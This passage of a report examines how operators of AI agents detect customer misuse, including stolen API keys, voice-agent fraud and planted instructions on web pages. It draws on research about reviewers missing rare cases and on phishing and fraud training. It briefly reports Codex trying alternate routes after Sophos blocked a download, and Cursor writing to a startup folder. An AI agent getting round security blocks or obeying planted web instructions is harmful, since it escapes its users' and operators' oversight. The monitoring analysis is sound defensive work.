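The quiet thefts are more worrying. Anthropic reports that the lone activist described earlier hid among the rightful owners' requests for a month. They targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. Anthropic's investigators eventually found both this campaign and the three-week key theft, but it's unclear whether any of the owners had noticed.

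Suppose a thief spends $200 a day on a stolen key. A small firm that normally spends $6 a day would see its bill rise more than thirtyfold. A large website builder that spends $10,000 a day would see a rise of 2%, which an ordinary busy day could easily cause. The large company is more likely to employ someone to watch for misuse, but that person will find this kind of theft harder to spot in the total bill.

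A better check would be for the large company to compare its own records with the lab's usage log. Every legitimate request should match a customer's project, and a thief's requests won't. The comparison takes some engineering but very little judgement, so software could do most of it. An employee would then need to know that an unmatched request might mean a stolen key, and be able to cancel the key without waiting for a meeting.

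### Voice and calling services

Phone agents should give operators good evidence of misuse, since the operator can have a transcript of what the agent told people. They also appeal to fraudsters. Kriplani (2025), in *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*, warned that attackers could use Retell AI, which runs on OpenAI's models, to make large numbers of fake calls. An outside researcher, Keegan Parr, had reported the problem. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, notified Retell in August 2025 and published the warning in November, having received no statement from the company.

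That was a warning about what could happen, and it was not based on a confirmed fraud. Retell does check its customers' calls, and some customers complain about the checks on its forum. *ToS Violation Flag on New Account* describes a customer who wanted to make cold calls about real estate, passed the identity check and made several test calls. Retell blocked the agent the next day. It may have caught a fraudster quickly, or it may have blocked a legitimate business that had done everything Retell asked.

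In *Repeated Flagging of Outbound Call Agent*, another customer, evan.chu, says Retell repeatedly flagged an agent as a "Transfer Scam". According to the customer, the agent calls people to confirm prescription refills and mail orders. Software could mistake these calls for a scam because both a pharmacy and a scammer might phone a stranger and ask them to confirm personal details. Retell unblocked the agent "quite quickly" at least once, which suggests a false alarm.

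A firm that calls on a client's behalf can look like an impersonator for the same reason. In the forum thread *Urgent*, someone who replied describes a customer who cleared up such a case by sending Retell proof of the client relationship. Vapi, a rival service, suspended a customer who says they work for property managers. In *Fraud alert on account*, Vapi's support lists a sudden rise in calls as a possible trigger. A storm that damages many roofs could also cause such a rise.

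These reports come only from the customers, and a scammer would also claim to be innocent. Public evidence of a calling service catching a real scam before anyone else is hard to find. This may be partly because scammers who lose their accounts have less reason than honest customers to complain in public. So the forums could make the services' checks look worse than they are.

*Fraud on my account* describes a clearer case of a business catching fraud on its own agent. A Retell customer reports that someone was triggering its sales agent to call expensive numbers in the Philippines, a kind of fraud in which the criminals take a share of what the calls cost. The business noticed that the agent was dialling the same few numbers repeatedly, that many calls lasted exactly 4 minutes 57 seconds, and that phone charges were far too high compared with the rest of the invoice.

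Someone read the invoice and thought it looked odd, which took no specialist knowledge of AI. The business caught the fraud while it was still going on, but had already paid for much of it. It asked for refunds on its last three invoices, so the calls had probably been going on for a while.

Companies that clone voices can also check whether the speaker has agreed, and a lack of consent is one of the few signs of misuse they can see before the first fake call. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined didn't take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, one of the six, says it vets customers at sign-up, blocks clones of celebrities' voices and takes reports from the public.

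Some companies don't look for misuse. Text, which makes customer-service chat software, doesn't proactively monitor content, according to its *Transparency Report for Digital Services Act* (2025). It reported no moderation actions of its own and no complaints in 2025. There may have been no misuse to find, but a company that had missed hundreds of cases could have published the same report.

Labs publish more about the misuse they catch, though much of it involves no operator. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT directly. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. These cases are good evidence of what labs can catch among their direct customers, but much weaker evidence of how often a lab catches someone using a website builder or a calling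 service.

### Innocent agents that look like attackers

A person who can see everything an agent does may still misread its actions. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined which security rules AI coding agents set off on its customers' Windows computers during one week in June 2026. Sophos wrote many of these rules to catch human attackers. Rules against stealing login details accounted for 56% of the blocks, measured by the number of machines affected, and rules against running suspicious commands or programs accounted for 29%.

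Many of the password alerts came from a rule that blocks programs from unlocking the login data saved in a browser. A thief would unlock this data to get into someone's accounts, but a coding agent may do so to carry out a task its user requested on a website. Sophos judged one such example almost certainly harmless.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the programming language Python from its official website. Sophos' software blocked the attempt, so the agent tried several variations and then switched to a different tool, all within about ten minutes. Changing tools after a block used to suggest a skilled human attacker, since a simple malicious program would just fail. Now an agent may do the same thing just to finish an ordinary job.

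These figures come from Sophos, which sells the security software and calls them a first pass. They give only shares of the blocks, without the number of machines or real attacks, so they can't show how often an innocent agent sets off an alarm or what fraction of alarms would be real attacks. The computers belonged to Sophos' customers, and an operator's own logs might look different. But an operator whose agents write and run code for customers will probably see some of the same confusion.

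Conversely, a harmful project that someone spreads over separate requests or several providers can look harmless to each party that sees only part of it.

Most alerts have an innocent explanation, but some may not. Sophos found one case in which the coding agent Cursor tried to add a file to the folder of programs that run when the computer starts. Attackers do this to keep their access after a restart. The file's name suggested that it belonged to a file-conversion app, but Sophos didn't have its contents and couldn't confirm what it was for. An operator who got the same alert could have asked the customer about the file.

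## Why is rare misuse hard for trained people to catch?

Suppose a website builder handles 100,000 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's run of work with the agent, and ten of those sessions are misuse. Even a reviewer who catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless sessions would flag about 1,008 sessions a day, about 1,000 of them harmless.

### The arithmetic

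The formula for precision is:

precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Here h is the hit rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of all sessions that are flagged misuse, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. In the example, h is 0.8, f is 0.01 and b is 0.0001, so precision is about 0.8%. If each flag takes five minutes to review, a day's flags take 84 hours, which is more than a day's work for ten full-time reviewers.

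| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 84 |
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 84 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 9 |

Raising the hit rate from 50% to 80% is worthwhile because it catches three more cases a day, but it barely changes precision. Nearly all the flags come from the 99,990 harmless sessions, so cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth makes precision about nine times higher. At an 80% hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or eight wrong flags a day, for half the flags to be real.

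Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins, finding that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is what limits its performance. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm without considering how rare the problem is. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a company that commits this fallacy acts on every alarm and incurs high costs, while a company that ignores the alarms gets no benefit from having them.

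A monitor would usually screen sessions first, and a person would review the ones it flags. Misuse is much more common among those flagged sessions than among all sessions, but only eight of the 1,008 are real cases. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, they will act against about 56 customers a day, of whom 50 have done nothing wrong. The 5% error rate may be optimistic, because the harmless sessions a monitor flags tend to be the ones that most resemble misuse.

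### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A course can increase the share of misuse that someone catches either by teaching them to tell misuse from harmless work or by making them more willing to raise an alarm. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two effects.

Suppose a reviewer mentally scores every session by how suspicious it looks. Harmless sessions mostly score low and misuse mostly scores high, but the two groups overlap. A student copying a bank's login page for practice may look more suspicious than a careful fraudster. The reviewer flags every session that scores above a threshold, called the criterion. Researchers measure the reviewer's ability to tell the two groups apart, or sensitivity, as d′, which is the distance between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

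If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 3.2. Suppose a course only makes this reviewer more suspicious, and they lower their threshold until they catch nine of the ten cases. Their false alarm rate would rise to about 3%, and they would flag nearly 3,000 sessions a day, which would take almost 250 hours to review. If the company counted only hits, it would think the course had worked, even though it was spending more than 160 extra hours a day to catch one more case.

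Useful training increases correct detections without increasing false alarms. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1961 symposium where a participant reported that practice had increased people's correct detections and reduced their false alarms. He supposed that they had become stricter about reporting a signal. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed. He argued that stricter watchers would also have made fewer correct detections, so practice must have improved their ability to tell signals from non-signals.

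Training can also teach people warning signs that harmless cases share. *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?* compared ways of teaching people to recognise fraudulent emails, and participants in each group were too suspicious of genuine ones. One participant rejected a genuine email because it came from a mayor's office, and fraudsters often invoke authority.

### Attention over a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how, in 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his best-known experiments, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, and the decline in detection was clear after the first half hour. Mackworth found a similar decline when people listened for sounds.

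A half-hour break, a phone call in the middle of the watch, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect, which suggests that a course that mostly tells staff to be vigilant won't help much.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about what gets worse during a watch. Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory found that people became stricter about what they reported but could still tell signals from non-signals just as well. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that people watching for a brief pause in a steadily moving clock hand got worse at telling signals from non-signals.

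By the late 1970s, most researchers thought this ability fell only in certain tasks, mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies then found that it fell in many more kinds of task. But *Beyond detection rate* explains that when people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter threshold can lower only their hits, which looks exactly like a loss of ability in researchers' measurements.

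One experiment tested whether people lose the ability to spot targets or set a stricter threshold for reporting them. Participants had to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For some, the stream included a few animals without four legs, which gave them more chances to make a mistake. When the researchers compared responses to the two kinds of animal, the loss of ability disappeared but the stricter threshold remained. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored much of the earlier evidence. Klein and Feltmate think some apparent losses of ability are artefacts, but that nobody has good grounds to dismiss them all.

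People may also stop paying attention for a while. During that time they report nothing, so both their hits and their false alarms fall. Researchers can mistake this for a change in people's threshold for reporting misuse or their ability to detect it.

People's expectations of how common misuse is probably matter too. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which people began by overestimating how often signals would appear, then reported fewer as they learned how rare the signals were. Staff who have just finished a course full of examples of misuse may adjust in the same way. If so, a test at the end of the course would overstate how much they will catch a month later.

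### Why people miss rare things

Rare things are hard to find even when people don't have to keep watch for a long time and the target stays in view. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for target objects in cluttered pictures, for as long as they liked. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this effect in many kinds of search, including examining medical images and looking for road hazards.

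The effect also seems to apply to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 healthy ones to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The 14 radiologists, who each saw only some of the scans, missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital.

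The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. Hits and false alarms were both less frequent in the clinic, which suggests that the radiologists used a stricter threshold there. But they may also have been worse at telling the scans apart, because the rates give a d′ (a measure of that ability) of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The two settings also differed in ways besides the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake.

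Very rare items may be even harder to spot. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analyses millions of searches by players of a game who had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator could have a similar problem with particular kinds of misuse, since a reviewer who sees fake login pages every day may see a stolen key only once a year.

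### Threshold, attention or haste?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons came with enough data to include. The analysis excluded experiments with targets rarer than 1%, so it provides little evidence about a base rate of 0.01%.

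People looking for rare things also give up sooner. Someone reading an agent's log could skim the first page, see nothing wrong and close the file before reaching the step where the agent copied the customer database.

Another explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, the rarity of the target usually added little to the predictions.

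This result probably doesn't overturn the older explanation. The best-fitting model of missed targets had no link between rarity and mind wandering, so it can't explain why rare targets are easier to miss. Each person also saw targets at only one rate, and the models seem to have given each person their own baseline, which could hide some of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

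People miss some rare targets just because they answer too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the basic experiment with pictures of tools hidden among other objects. When tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of displays, people missed 10%, 19% and 31% of them. A second group, who could press a key to correct their previous answer, missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of them had noticed the tool a moment after saying there wasn't one.

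Fleck and Mitroff thought radiologists wouldn't have this problem, because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while the people in the experiment took less than three seconds. The later hospital study suggests that slow, careful experts still miss rare things. An undo button would still be easy to add to a review queue, but it would help most when staff are clicking through alerts quickly.

### Attempts to fix it

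Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Having two people search gave mixed results and is expensive.

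*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that people did much better when asked to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was there. This method needs no training, but it flags an item every time. When other researchers also asked people whether the item they picked was really a target, the low-prevalence effect returned. An operator could still use the method to find the most suspicious session in each batch, but someone would then have to decide whether it was misuse, which is the kind of judgment people got wrong when targets were rare.

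False feedback helps too, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-scan experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer. An employer who lied to staff about their mistakes would probably also get more false alarms, and lose their trust when they found out.

The most promising remedy is to plant test cases, which are harmless imitations of a threat, in real work. Wolfe and colleagues found that a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards, though *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead scattered planted cases through the work. In their first experiment, people found more of the real targets, and false alarms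 stayed very low.

Their next experiment had two kinds of target, T and O. When every planted case was a T, people got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because people looked sooner at items that resembled the targets they had seen most often, without inspecting more of the display. If the same thing happens with agent logs, planting fake phishing sites would help staff find phishing sites but not stolen keys.

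The first experiment also planted many cases, enough to raise the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the queue of 1,008 flags, an operator would have to plant about 325 cases a day, which would take another 27 hours to review. Planting fewer cases also helped, but less. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan.

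### From laboratory screens to agent logs

The arithmetic applies to any operator, whether people or software do the checking. Applying the experimental results takes more care, because the experiments used dials, letters, pictures and scans rather than agent logs.

The decline in attention over a watch probably matters less for someone reading logs than for someone monitoring an agent live. In the classic experiments the signal soon disappeared, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view. A log stays on the screen, so reviewers can reread it if they notice that they lost concentration.

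The effect of rare targets seems more likely to apply to log review, since it appears even when people can look for as long as they want. The invented review queue also has a base rate of 0.8%, close to the 1% in the hospital study. Reviewers would catch between five and six of the eight real cases if they missed 30%, and about seven if they missed 12%. Nobody knows whether these miss rates would apply to logs, which people have to read and interpret.

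Without feedback, the effect could even reverse. People who judge cases one at a time and never learn whether they were right sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target as real targets become rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe this in several simple judgement tasks, though in experiments with road hazards and blood cells, people without feedback hardly changed their thresholds in either direction. Reviewers judge flagged sessions in much the same way, so those who rarely hear what happened next might begin to suspect more innocent customers.

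The feedback that reviewers do get is likely to be mostly about false alarms. A customer whose account was wrongly suspended will complain within hours, while a fraudster who gets through will say nothing. Over time, reviewers could conclude that their suspicions are usually wrong and start to require more evidence before they flag anything.

Training could also do more for operators than these experiments suggest. People in the laboratory knew exactly what they were looking for, such as a letter T, and the radiologists had between 5 and 30 years' experience. A support worker at a website builder may never have seen what a stolen key looks like in a usage log. Training could help them tell misuse from ordinary use, at least until they know the signs as well as the radiologists knew theirs. After that, they might still miss nearly a third of the misuse cases because they see them so rarely.

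## Does training help office workers catch phishing?

Many employers teach their staff to recognise phishing emails, then test them with harmless fake ones. An employer can send these fakes to thousands of people at once, so researchers know far more about training people to spot phishing than about training them to spot misuse of AI agents.

An employee who clicks the link in a simulated phishing email usually lands on a page that explains the mistake and lists the warning signs. Researchers call this embedded training. Many employers also require a general security course once a year.

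### The trial at UC San Diego Health

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed how 19,789 employees of a large medical centre handled fake phishing emails over eight months. The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent them one email a month from a set of ten. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general tips or tips based on the email they had just fallen for.

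Averaged across the ten emails, people in the training groups clicked about 12% of the time and people in the control group about 14%. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Click rates depended much more on the email. Fewer than 2% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

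The 1.7 points are an average for everyone in the training groups, including people who never clicked and so never saw a training page. Judging by the number of first-time training sessions, only about 57% of people in these groups saw one during the trial. The 1.7-point average fairly measures what the employer got from the programme, but it may understate how much a lesson helps someone who reads it.

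Most people didn't read it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24% of them.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who were sent an exercise but never finished one. For someone who would otherwise click on 12% of fake emails, that would mean clicking on about 10%. However, people chose whether to finish, and the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But finishing a static page only meant pressing a button at the bottom, while finishing an exercise meant answering every question, so finishing an exercise may have been a better sign that someone was careful.

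The annual course made no visible difference. Employees who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and the comparison would miss a benefit that never fades. Such a benefit seems unlikely, since earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within about five months.

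### A lesson or a reminder?

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) got a worse result in *Phishing in Organizations*. They studied more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months, and the company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half didn't. The half with the training page took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

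The page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, though, so this explanation is tentative.

A later experiment suggests that the content of a training page hardly matters. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues compared a training page with a plain warning email in a six-week test with 4,554 employees and three fake phishing emails. The warning went to people who had typed in a password, and to their managers, and said that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

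Among employees who fell for at least one fake email, 7.9% of those who got no follow-up (ten people) fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who got the training page (one person) and 1.5% of those who got the warning email (two people). These numbers are small, but repeat failures overall were also less common with either kind of follow-up than with none. The training page did no better than the warning email, and people who got the warning clicked on fewer links.

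Lain and colleagues concluded that the page had worked as a reminder. They interviewed 25 employees, most of whom had failed at least two of the tests. Almost none had read the page, and the few who had read it felt they already knew what it said. One blamed the volume of email: "You just click: Next, next, next." Compulsory training for people who had failed twice had no measurable benefit, and offering chocolates for reports didn't increase reporting. But the warning email contained a threat, so fear of getting into trouble may have helped as much as the reminder.

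If reminders wear off, that could also explain why the two studies disagree about the training page. Employees in the later study got a fake email roughly every two weeks, while those in the 15-month study got one about every two months.

The biggest improvement in either study came from warnings on the emails. Over the 15 months, employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while a group of the same size who saw a short generic warning clicked 1,427 times. A longer warning that gave reasons did about as well. But the company put these warnings only on its fake phishing emails. In normal use they would also appear on genuine emails, and people might learn to ignore them. An operator's staff would have the same reason to ignore a monitor that often flags harmless sessions.

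*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training at an American financial technology firm. One group watched videos and took a quiz, another also did interactive exercises, and a control group got no training until the trial was over. The firm then sent each of the 12,511 employees one fake email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

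The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its result. The control group had only 462 people, of whom about 45 clicked, so the true effect of training could be anything from a drop of about two percentage points in the click rate to a rise of more than three. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't rule out one as small as San Diego's. Trained employees also seemed to do relatively better on the hardest emails and worse on the easy ones, though splitting the control group by difficulty leaves very few people to compare them with.

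### Better results without a control group

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger improvement. It covers one year and more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of fake emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January, before the training, to 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

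The study had no untrained control group, so it's unclear how much of the fall in the failure rate came from training. Employees got different phishing emails over the year, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. A switch to emails that were easier to spot could have halved the failure rate even if employees had learned nothing.

Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. But most of these people would probably have avoided falling for a second email anyway. Each employee got about ten emails, and employees fell for about 5% of all the emails sent. If everyone had a 5% chance of falling for each email and nobody learned anything, almost 80% of the people who fell for one would never fall for another.

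Companies that sell training advertise even larger effects. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports KnowBe4's claim that African organisations can reduce their susceptibility to phishing by 79% after a year of training. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, where people who had just taken it did no better than people who were overdue for it. A fall in susceptibility over time is weak evidence that training works unless similar untrained people improved less.

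### People who keep clicking

Some employees fail these tests repeatedly. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 17 fake phishing campaigns at a large university between 2016 and 2020. An employee who had clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who hadn't.

Clicking on a phishing email and then seeing a friendly training page may make people more careless, or some people may always be more likely to click because they work under more pressure or know less about computers. Hydari and colleagues used statistical models to separate these explanations, and estimated that a click and the page that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

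If the lowest estimate of the earlier click's effect is right, lasting differences between people may account for 85–90% of the repeat clicking that simpler models would attribute to that click. If the highest is right, they account for less than half. Employers should still be wary of assuming that someone who keeps failing needs another lesson. Better technical protection may do more good.

The design of the page also seemed to matter. When the page had none of the features the researchers looked for, clicking once raised the chance of clicking again by about 6 percentage points. That increase almost disappeared when the page both explained how the email had exploited people's emotions or mental shortcuts and urged them to report suspicious emails. Marking the warning signs on a copy of the email seemed to raise the chance of another click slightly. People who spent at least 20 seconds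 on the page were more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds.

These findings about pages are much less certain than a randomised trial's would be. The university paired each email with one page, so the page's effect is hard to separate from the email's. All the pages with emotional explanations followed emails that aroused people's curiosity, and people who fell for that kind of email were less likely to click again anyway.

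People were also more likely to repeat a mistake when the next email used the same tricks. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on another by about 11 percentage points if both used the same set of tricks, and by about 4 if they had none in common. Someone who falls for urgent requests may rarely fall for fake prize draws, so a single score for "phishing awareness" could hide which tricks that person needs to practice spotting.

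### Knowing the signs and noticing them

Security training does improve people's knowledge and attitudes. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. On these and similar outcomes, training improved the average score by 1.02 times the typical spread of scores (d = 1.02). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 85% of untrained people.

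For behaviour, d was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so training might change what people do by a useful amount or not at all. The gain at San Diego, converted to the same scale, was about 0.06.

The Leiden team last searched for studies in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, too early to include the San Diego trial, the financial technology trial or the experiment with warning emails. Older research was more encouraging, and most of the 142 papers in *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* reported that training helped.

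Part of the reason may be that many early studies took place in laboratories. The volunteers knew they were there to learn about security, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. Employees have full inboxes and other work to finish. They may know the warning signs and still not think to look for them when a phishing email arrives.

Support staff at a website builder are in much the same position as office workers. Someone helping a customer fix a broken button may know that fraudsters copy bank pages but never ask why this customer is building one. Abuse analysts look for misuse as their job, so the phishing results probably apply less to them.

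Knowing the warning signs could also matter more at an operator than in an ordinary office. The employees who kept falling for fake emails in the interview study already knew the signs of phishing, but an operator's support workers may not know the signs of a stolen key. The phishing trials may therefore underestimate how much training helps against an unfamiliar threat, at least for people who are paying attention.

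### Reporting as a shared alarm

An employee who ignores a phishing email protects only their own account. If they report it, the company can remove it from everyone else's inbox. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and its case for measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

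Reporting is also closer to what an operator needs from its staff. A customer who uses a website builder to make a fake bank page wants to fool strangers, not the company's employees. The employees need to notice the fraud and tell someone who can stop it.

In the 15-month study, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees reported only about 9% of the fake phishing emails they received. That can be enough when a phishing email goes to many people, as it often does, because the company needs only one of them to report it. It would be a very poor rate for a person watching alone.

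If each of n recipients independently has a chance p of reporting an email, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People who receive the email | Chance of a report if each has a 9% chance | Chance of a report if each has an 18% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 10 | 61% | 86% |
| 50 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Doubling each employee's chance of reporting a phishing email catches twice as many attacks when the email goes to one person, but adds almost nothing when it goes to 50, because at least one of them is likely to report it even if they are all quite inattentive. This assumes that recipients respond independently, which isn't fully true, since a very convincing email may fool nearly everyone.

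About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and that one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That timing is optimistic if only eight people report it. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of getting at least one in that time is 57%. Within half an hour, it is about 94%. The company sent its fake emails at random times, so nobody measured how employees would respond to a real mass mailing.

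Employees don't always report a phishing email before someone clicks on it. At the financial technology firm, employees both clicked on and reported 17 of the fake emails, and the first report came before the first click for nine of them. A report made after the first click can still protect everyone who hasn't opened the email yet.

**Accuracy.** Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, but this seems to include reports of the company's own fake emails. Of the 7,191 reports about other emails, 3,531 were about harmless emails and 2,371 were about spam or unwanted newsletters, so at most 18% were about real threats. Software checked the reports and left people to decide only 689 cases in 15 months, or about one and a half a day. Without it, reports with such low precision could have overwhelmed the IT department.

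The reports were still very useful. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers linked the reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for all 15 months. Of those who reported anything, 90% sent in six emails or fewer, so the steady rate didn't depend on constant effort from any one person. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more, but the feedback may not be the cause, because people who report often are also more likely to get one right.

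It's less clear that training produces more reports. At the financial technology firm, trained employees reported 9.7% of the fake emails and untrained ones 8.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. DomainTools quotes a much larger difference from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches. Recently trained people reported about 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. But people weren't randomly assigned to training, so the gap could arise because employers that train their staff often also do more to encourage reporting.

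### When could one report stop an agent's misuse?

Reporting works against phishing because many people see the same message and the company can remove it from all their inboxes. Some misuse of agents has these features. A fake bank page on a website builder may get thousands of visitors, any of whom could report it, and the operator can then take it down before more people see it. But most of those visitors don't work for the operator, so the operator can train only the staff who handle their reports.

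Reports of planted instructions could help in a similar way. If someone hides an instruction on a popular web page, agents run by many operators may read it. An operator that noticed could tell the lab, which might be able to protect the others. The attacker who went after about thirty AI companies in four days gave the early targets a chance to warn the later ones. However, rival operators may have no quick way to share a warning, unlike employees of one company, who can all press the same report button.

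A company usually gets no such help with a stolen key, because perhaps only one person ever looks at its usage log or invoice. The same is true when a customer privately asks an agent to break into someone's network. If the only person who could notice the misuse has a 9% chance of reporting it, the company's chance of getting a report is also 9%.

Better training would matter most in these cases, because no colleague is likely to catch what that person misses. But if it raised reporting by less than one percentage point, as it seemed to at the financial technology firm, the company would still miss about nine cases in ten.

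## Does training help bank staff catch fraud and money laundering?

Awareness training has had its most impressive results in bank branches. In one American study, employees who had taken an online course on fraud against older customers saved those customers twelve times as much money per head as employees who hadn't, a far larger effect than any in the phishing trials. The evidence on money laundering is thinner and less encouraging. But it may matter more for operators, because a money launderer is usually the bank's own customer, just as a fraudster who makes a fake bank page with a website builder is a customer of the company that runs it.

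### The BankSafe study

BankSafe is a free course from AARP, an American nonprofit for people aged 50 and over. The employee plays a bank teller serving an older customer who is being defrauded. They pick out the warning signs, choose what to do and see how much money those choices could save. The course concentrates on how to respond during the fraud, by slowing things down, asking questions and finding out what the customer has already told the fraudster. According to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*, staff who suspected fraud often delayed the payment or put a hold on the account. They also left a note on the account to alert other branches.

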